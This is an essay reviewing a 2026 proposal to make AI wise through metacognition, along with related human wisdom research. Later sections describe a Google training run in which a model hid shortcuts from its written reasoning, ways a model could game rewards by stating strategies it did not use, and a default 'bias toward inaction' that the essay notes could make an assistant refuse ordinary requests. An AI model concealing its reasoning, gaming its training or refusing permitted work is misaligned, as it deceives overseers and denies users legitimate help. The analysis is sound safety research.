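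The idea of perspectival metacognition comes from Grossmann and the 2020 model, but several of the six skills have older sources. The AI paper credits viewpoint balancing to the psychologist Robert Sternberg and epistemic deference to Michael Basseches. For the idea of strategies that manage other strategies, it cites a 1990 framework by Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, who studied how people monitor their own memory.

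The combination changes Johnson's theory. In 2023, he and his coauthors called narratives the "currency of thought" under radical uncertainty. In the newer account, narratives are one of several kinds of strategy, and metacognition has to choose among them. This partly answers Newell and Szollosi's question. Context adaptability would be the relevant skill, though the account again gives little detail about how it works.

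The 2026 definition of wisdom also omits moral aspirations, one of the two foundations of Grossmann's model. A swindler could be good at recognizing ignorance, imagining scenarios and understanding other people's interests. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that most models of wisdom include concern for the common good. They suggest that this may often be the most effective policy even for a selfish person, because he will meet the same partners again or has a reputation to protect. This is plausible for a shopkeeper with regular customers, but less so for someone who can cheat strangers and disappear.

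### Wise reasoning and cooperation

Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel tested whether wise reasoning makes people more cooperative in three online experiments, reported in *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation* (2017). They used a public goods game, in which four anonymous players each decide how much of a small bonus to put into a shared pot. The experimenters double the pot and divide it equally among the players. If each player starts with 40 cents and contributes all of it, each ends up with 80 cents. But players get back only half a cent for each cent they contribute, so someone who keeps the full 40 cents while the others contribute everything ends up with a dollar.

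Earlier research had found that people contribute less when they think longer. In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 634 participants to decide within ten seconds, told others to wait at least ten seconds, and gave the rest no time instructions. Participants also answered 22 questions about how they had reasoned during a conflict with a friend. Among those told to wait, people with higher wise-reasoning scores contributed more (p = .002). In the other two groups, the scores were not reliably related to contributions.

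The evidence that waiting affected wise and less wise reasoners differently is weaker. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers pooled the rushed group with the group that had no instructions (p = .019), but narrowly missed significance when they analyzed all three groups separately (p = .055).

The other two experiments manipulated people's viewpoint. In one, 547 participants thought about the decision using either "I" or their own name and third-person pronouns. Those who used "I" contributed less the longer they took, while those who used the third person showed no reliable decline. In the other, 464 participants saw a banner at the top of the survey reading either "here and now" or "bird's-eye view". Taking longer went with lower contributions only in the "here and now" group.

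The last experiment also told some people to wait at least ten seconds, but this had no significant direct effect on contributions, whichever banner people saw. The pattern therefore depends largely on how long participants chose to take, and slow deciders may differ from fast ones in other ways. Grossmann and his coauthors acknowledge that time taken was a more robust predictor than the instruction to wait. They describe the effects as small to moderate, with standardized sizes between 0.17 and 0.44.

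Johnson and colleagues cite the study to support the claim that people with wise metacognition are more oriented toward the common good. The experiments support a narrower conclusion, that an outside viewpoint seems to prevent the drop in generosity that otherwise accompanies longer thought. When people decided without being told to wait, the wiser reasoners were no more generous than anyone else.

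### Is wisdom a stable trait?

In the first cooperation experiment, the researchers averaged five aspects of wise reasoning into one score for each person. This makes sense if the aspects reflect a single underlying trait, much as scores on different mental tests may reflect general intelligence. Smith, Dorfman and colleagues, including Grossmann, tested that assumption in *Wisdom Reconsidered* (2025).

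The researchers followed 499 North American adults for a year. On several occasions, participants recalled a bad experience and rated how far they had used four features of wisdom: intellectual humility, recognition of uncertainty and change, perspective taking, and the search for a compromise. The researchers then compared latent factor models, which explain the features by a shared hidden trait, with network models, which treat them as separate but connected.

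The network model fit better. People's use of the features also varied across situations and was less stable over time than their personality or well-being. The features were related differently within one person over time than across people. Researchers therefore cannot compare wiser people with less wise ones to infer how a person becomes wiser.

These results fit the idea of wisdom as a set of distinct skills that people use when a situation calls for them. They are harder to reconcile with research that gives each person a single wisdom score, including the 2017 experiment. Still, the study covered only some of the six skills and relied on self-reports. It did not test whether the skills manage heuristics and narratives as the two-level account proposes, or whether they lead to better decisions.

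In one result relevant to training, people who reported more self-distancing and more distress than usual also reported more of the wisdom features three months later. The order of events is encouraging for the diary method, but the researchers did not assign people to distance themselves, so something else may have caused both changes. Few studies in this field follow people over time. *Wisdom in time* (2025), a literature review, found that many conclusions about how wisdom develops or what it leads to came from data collected at a single point in time.

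### The Wise Judgment Consortium

Grossmann now directs an international project on how people in different cultures make difficult decisions. The University of Waterloo announced the project's grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, and its team of 30 researchers from 12 countries, in *International project on wisdom and decision making awarded $1.5 million in funding* (2024). The foundation's page, *Wisdom Across Cultures Beyond Traditional Decision-making Paradigms*, gives the amount as $1,103,093 and the dates as November 2024 to October 2027. The two amounts roughly agree if Waterloo's is in Canadian dollars and the foundation's is in US dollars. The consortium's page *The Team* lists Johnson as one of five lead researchers.

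The consortium plans to identify common challenges in each culture, such as moral dilemmas and personal conflicts, and ask people which strategies they consider wise. It will then build models to work out why a strategy succeeds in some situations but not others. Abhishek Dedhe, a postdoctoral fellow with Grossmann and Johnson, works on agent-based models of wise decisions, according to the University of Waterloo's *Post Docs* page. Researchers use such models to simulate interactions among many individuals who follow set rules.

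The simulations matter because the surveys can measure only what people believe to be wise. The Templeton World Charity Foundation describes wisdom in this project as what most members of a society would consider beneficial for a particular challenge, and a majority can be mistaken. Simulations could test whether popular strategies work, but a programmer must specify the possible actions and their results, which nobody can do under radical uncertainty. The models may therefore be more informative about changing or unfamiliar conditions than about problems whose outcomes nobody can list.

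The consortium's project page, *About The Project*, describes the planned method and recommends background reading, including Johnson's article on Conviction Narrative Theory. The consortium has not yet reported results there.

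## The proposal for wise AI

In the second half of their 2026 article, Johnson and colleagues apply their account of human wisdom to machines. They argue that metacognition is the main weakness of current AI systems, and that improving it would make them more robust, easier to understand, more cooperative and safer. The article is an opinion piece in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* and contains no experiment, so their argument relies on an analogy with people and on other researchers' studies of AI.

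The eleven authors come from several fields. Yoshua Bengio, Melanie Mitchell and Bernhard Schölkopf are AI researchers, and Kate Larson is a computer scientist who helped write a 2020 research agenda on cooperative AI. Amir-Hossein Karimi works in computer engineering at Waterloo, and Tobias Gerstenberg is a psychologist at Stanford. Nick Chater, a behavioral scientist at Warwick, had earlier objected to Conviction Narrative Theory because people may make up their narratives after they act. The AI article raises the same problem for machines that explain themselves.

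Johnson's public remarks are blunter than the article. In the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems*, he called wisdom an important human skill that AI lacks, and compared AI to a "child genius". He said nobody would give a toddler the nuclear codes, even if the toddler were the smartest person in the world. The article acknowledges that language models have "rudimentary forms of metacognition", such as sorting math problems by the method needed and, on easier problems, telling whether a step went in the right direction. In Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom*, Chater said AI must learn to reflect on its own reasoning to become a reliable partner. Both universities called the study the first to propose realistic ways of making AI wise, although the article cites a 2024 paper on engineering wisdom into learning machines.

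### Robustness, explanation and cooperation

A robust system works well in conditions that its training did not cover. Johnson and colleagues say a system can fall short by being unreliable, and giving very different answers to similar questions, by being biased, and erring in a predictable direction, or by being inflexible, and doing worse on unfamiliar input. They expect a wise system to notice when it treats similar cases differently, look for gaps in its training data, and lower its confidence in new situations. The part about training data is the least convincing, because a biased model may judge its data with the same bias.

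For explainability, Johnson and his coauthors consider two theories of how people give reasons. On the classical view, people observe their own strategies at work and can report them, so a machine with a similar design could do the same. On Chater's view, people observe only their decisions and infer the reasons afterward. Such a machine could at best produce a useful story about itself, which might still constrain what it did next but would not be a record of how it reached its decision. They leave the question open, though the answer matters greatly to anyone who hopes to check an AI system by reading its explanations.

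Cooperation requires partners to understand each other, communicate credibly and keep their promises. People manage this partly because they share emotions such as guilt, which discourage cheating. An AI system may not share these emotions and may overestimate what its human partner can follow. Metacognition could lead it to check the partner's abilities and decide which signs of honesty to trust, but it would not by itself give the system a substitute for guilt.

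### Strategies instead of values

Johnson and colleagues think the main safety risk for now is systems that work badly, such as a shoddy surgical robot or a biased parole algorithm. A system with well-calibrated confidence could focus its checks on the most likely errors and recognize high-risk moments. This half of their safety argument is more modest than the other and easier to accept.

The other half concerns machines far more capable than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that pursues its goal of making paper clips until it has turned the whole Earth into them and killed everyone in its way. AI alignment aims to prevent such disasters by ensuring that AI systems pursue the goals their users intend. This is difficult because people leave so many assumptions unspoken. A factory manager would never think to tell employees not to destroy the planet, because they already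 know. Johnson and colleagues therefore regard specifying a goal as an intractable problem of the kind people solve with wisdom.

They also question whether AI should be aligned with a particular set of values. People disagree with one another, and cultures rank values such as happiness and liberty differently. Today's values may also be wrong, as many past values now seem to have been, and building them into AI could stall moral progress.

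Johnson and colleagues drew different conclusions from these objections in the two versions of the paper. In November 2024, they presented wise AI as an alternative to aligning AI with specific values, and wrote that alignment "may not be a feasible or even desirable engineering goal". In the final version, they recommended wise social interaction "in addition to or perhaps instead of alignment", and said that such interaction may be necessary to achieve alignment's goals. They also cut a warning that an AI aligned with its user is still dangerous if the user is a criminal, a terrorist or a hostile government.

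That warning matters because the final article defines alignment in terms of what users intend, while most of its objections concern values for society as a whole. An assistant that does what its user intends needs some way to deal with the criminal, but it does not need to know whether to maximize total or average well-being.

Johnson and colleagues propose to align AI with sound reasoning strategies rather than the "right" values. One such strategy is a bias toward inaction, in which the system by default avoids any action that risks harm according to any of several conflicting human norms. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to open her late father's private letters. One norm protects his privacy and another gives his family a claim to the letters, so the assistant leaves them unopened by default. The system uses metacognition to regulate this strategy, by learning what the conflicting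 norms are and guarding against overconfidence.

The strategy reduces the need to choose one set of values but does not remove it, because someone still has to decide which norms count, what harm is, and whether refusing the daughter harms her. If any norm that anyone holds were enough to rule out an action, the assistant could do very little.

Chris Leong, who has written about the possibility of a "wisdom explosion", raised a related doubt in *Linkpost to a Summary of "Imagining and building wise machines"*. Leong called the paper's focus on metacognition insightful and thought it plausible that people agree more about metacognitive strategies than about values, but still expected disagreement to remain a challenge.

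The second part of the safety proposal is to embed AI in institutions. People's goals also conflict, but governments and markets often channel those conflicts productively. Johnson and colleagues suggest thinking of AI as a new type of agent within society, subject to similar influences. Human and artificial agents could then keep revising their values toward a "reflective equilibrium", in which general principles fit judgments about particular cases.

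In 2024, they added that safe AI may depend at least as much on constraining AI's power within institutions as on aligning its goals. This is a sensible approach to systems that people can still restrain. But institutions work on people partly because no individual is strong enough to ignore them, and the machine in Bostrom's story could ignore them. The article does not describe a specific law or agency that would restrain such a machine.

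### Could a wise AI have bad goals?

Johnson and colleagues ask whether wiser machines might bring their own dangers, as smarter ones do, and answer "perhaps not". They point out that people with wise metacognition are more oriented toward the common good. The cooperation experiments behind this statement support a narrower claim, and they tested people, who usually start with some concern for others.

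Leong was skeptical, citing the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. Leong saw no reason why wisdom should be an exception, but thought that making a model wiser might still improve its alignment somewhat.

The article's definition of wisdom supports Leong, because it leaves out moral aims, so a swindler's AI agent could count as wise. The argument that cooperation benefits even the selfish depends on repeated dealings and reputation. A machine powerful enough to do without partners, like the one in the paper clip story, would lack that incentive. The article itself lists the malicious use of wise AI as an open question.

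The proposal is much stronger for an AI that already tries to do what people want. It still has to find out what they want, and humility about its understanding of the goal would give it a reason to ask before doing anything drastic. Wise reasoning could therefore prevent accidents caused by badly specified goals, but the argument doesn't show that it would correct hostile goals.

The authors have three replies to such worries. They concede that building wise AI would be riskier than halting all AI progress, but consider it clearly better than racing ahead without wise metacognition. They also expect AI to remain a collaborative tool in the medium term. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), some components of AI research are becoming automated but humans remain involved, so this reply still holds, though for a shrinking share of the work. Finally, they expect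 the four benefits to reinforce one another. For example, a system that explains itself is easier for people to correct, though this depends on its explanations being true.

### Training a model to reason wisely

Johnson and colleagues suspect that people acquire heuristics mainly through experience and from each other, while metacognitive abilities come mainly from evolution. They therefore expect AI systems to learn heuristics from experience but doubt that experience alone will teach metacognition. Ordinary training scores a model's outputs and not its reasoning, so a model could learn to imitate a wise person's decisions, or to please a human judge for the wrong reasons.

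They suggest two remedies. One is to train in two steps. The model first learns to choose a strategy, for instance by recognizing when a situation calls for intellectual humility, and then learns to carry it out. The other is to ask the model for both its strategy and its answer, and reward only the correct combination. If *s* is 1 when the stated strategy is right and 0 when it is wrong, and *o* does the same for the output, the simplest version is:

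reward = *s* × *o*

In one example, a cardiologist named Daphne consults a junior colleague about a puzzling patient. A model gets no credit if it recommends deferring to the colleague but gives its strategy as "trust your judgment", or if it states the right strategy but then ignores the colleague.

This rule removes the reward for a lucky answer with a bad reason, but it still rewards a good answer with an invented reason. A model could reach its answer by some shortcut, name the strategy that the graders want to see, and still score 1 × 1. In 2024, Johnson and colleagues also suggested training models to defend their choices under "cross-examination" by wise people. That would make it harder for a model to keep claiming a strategy it hadn't used, but the training might also reward the ability to persuade.

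### Google's evidence on written reasoning

A result from Google shows how stated reasoning can become misleading. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) quotes details from Google's full report. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).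 In a comparable run without visibility into the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning some of its shortcuts.

Both the penalty and the proposed reward score what a model writes about its reasoning. But the penalty encourages a model to leave out any mention of shortcuts, while the reward encourages it to name a wise strategy. The reward also requires a correct answer. Google's result therefore does not show that the proposed training would fail, though it does show that a model's account of its reasoning can stop matching its behavior when training rewards or penalizes that account. Under the proposed training, a model might learn to write humble sentences without becoming more cautious. Developers might reduce this risk by scoring a separate statement of strategy, leaving the working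 notes unscored, and checking whether the two agree.

Cheng also reported that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, can control its written reasoning better than any current model. Metacognition, the skill that Johnson and colleagues want to build, includes regulating one's own thinking, so it could also help a model present reasoning that it did not use.

### Checkpoints and confidence

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the architecture of language models may prevent them from ever matching human metacognition, whatever training they receive, much as a squirrel will never speak however many conversations it hears. A language model produces one token at a time, a word or part of a word, and then reads it back along with everything before it. They note that its later layers do not feed back to earlier ones, and that it does not explicitly plan ahead.

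This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model that writes out its reasoning can read it back and revise it. At the start of Google's training run, the model's written reasoning included almost nine in ten of the shortcuts it used. Written reasoning can evidently show what a model is doing, at least until training discourages it.

One of the architectural ideas is a checkpoint that interrupts the model when it is too uncertain. The model must then try again or seek outside verification. Entropy, one of the suggested measures of uncertainty, is high when probability is spread over many options and low when it is concentrated on one:

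*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If a model assigns a 50 percent probability to each of two diagnoses, the entropy is 1 bit. If it assigns them 95 and 5 percent, the entropy is about 0.29 bits. A checkpoint with a threshold of 0.5 bits would stop the first answer and let the second through.

The checkpoint works well only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 95 percent of the answers it gives with 95 percent confidence are correct. An overconfident model would get many wrong answers past the checkpoint. Trent Cash, listed by the University of Waterloo as a postdoctoral fellow, and three coauthors tested the accuracy of language models' confidence judgments in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (2025). In 2024, Johnson and colleagues cited a preprint of the study as evidence that models are overconfident. In the final article, they cite the study for the claim that models struggle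 to understand the strength of their evidence.

Even with perfect calibration, entropy measures uncertainty only among the possibilities the model includes, and under radical uncertainty the right diagnosis may not be one of them. This kind of checkpoint therefore suits problems with a known list of answers better than the intractable problems for which Johnson and colleagues say wisdom is needed.

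Their evidence about models' weaknesses is also aging. Besides overconfidence, they say that models invent answers instead of admitting ignorance and poorly understand their own goals and capabilities, but the studies they cite for this date from 2024 and 2025. In a later position paper, *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) still call models' self-correction fragile and often dependent on prompts or outside checks, but their sources for this are from 2022 to 2024. Google's result is recent, but it concerns whether a model's reasoning reveals its behavior, not whether the model knows what it does not know. The claim about explainability therefore has better current support than the claims about ignorance and overconfidence.

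### Measuring wisdom in machines

Calibration is relatively easy to measure, but it is only a small part of wisdom. In 2024, Johnson and colleagues named three difficulties in building a broader benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). A model may have memorized the answers from its training data, the scoring must cover the reasoning as well as the outcome, and the tasks must include enough context because the wise choice depends on details.

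Johnson and his coauthors propose to start with tasks that psychologists already use to measure wise reasoning in people. The model would read a new, detailed story about a social dilemma, or about a choice between options with no common scale, and reflect on what to do next. Human raters would score the reflection on criteria fixed in advance, and other models could take over the scoring if their scores were similar to the human raters'. Some of the stories should pose problems that AI agents may face themselves, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. They consider such tests a crucial start but no substitute for real-world experience, so they want society to integrate AI slowly.

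Leong worried that models would learn a shallow kind of metacognition, just good enough to satisfy the raters. This is the same loophole as in training, and it would get worse if developers used the benchmark as a training target. Evaluators could narrow it by changing a morally important detail in a story and checking whether the model's decision changes along with its explanation.

Leong also argued that wisdom sometimes consists of knowing what to do without being able to say why, which a test of reasoning would miss. Grossmann replied that most definitions of wisdom do not center on intuition, and that he had evidence from many countries that most cultures associate wise decisions mainly with deliberation. That evidence is about what people call wise, so it leaves open whether the best decisions are always the ones people can explain.

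Leong and Grossmann were closer on wise AI advisors. Leong is more interested in advisors that work with people than in wise AI that acts alone, partly because people can compensate for an advisor's weaknesses. Grossmann liked the idea and saw nothing in the paper against it. An advisor would also avoid some of the difficulties with goals, since a person would still make the decision, although a persuasive advisor with bad goals could also do harm.

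### From metacognition to control

Ji and colleagues try to define metacognition, the proposal's central concept, more precisely. They argue that the term has become unstable in AI research, where it can refer to prompting methods, confidence estimates, memory or tool use. In their framework, monitoring counts as metacognition only if the system can use the result to evaluate or control what it does next. Grossmann and Karimi helped write both this paper and the original proposal, so the paper develops the proposal but is not independent support for it.

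Suppose a medical model drafts several conflicting answers. It must interpret the conflict as a signal that evidence is missing, then act on it, perhaps by retrieving the patient's records. In stronger cases, it also applies the lesson later. Stating a strategy without changing its behavior would not meet this standard. Researchers could test this by altering the signal and observing whether the model's actions change.

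Ji and colleagues also include the setting in which people use the system, such as how it displays its signals, how those signals fit into people's work, and who is accountable for the result. The same warning may help one user, while another ignores it or relies on it too much. This makes the earlier idea of embedding AI in institutions somewhat more concrete, on the scale of a hospital ward rather than a whole society. A model may correctly flag a case it can't handle reliably, but the patient benefits only if a doctor sees the warning and has time to act on it.
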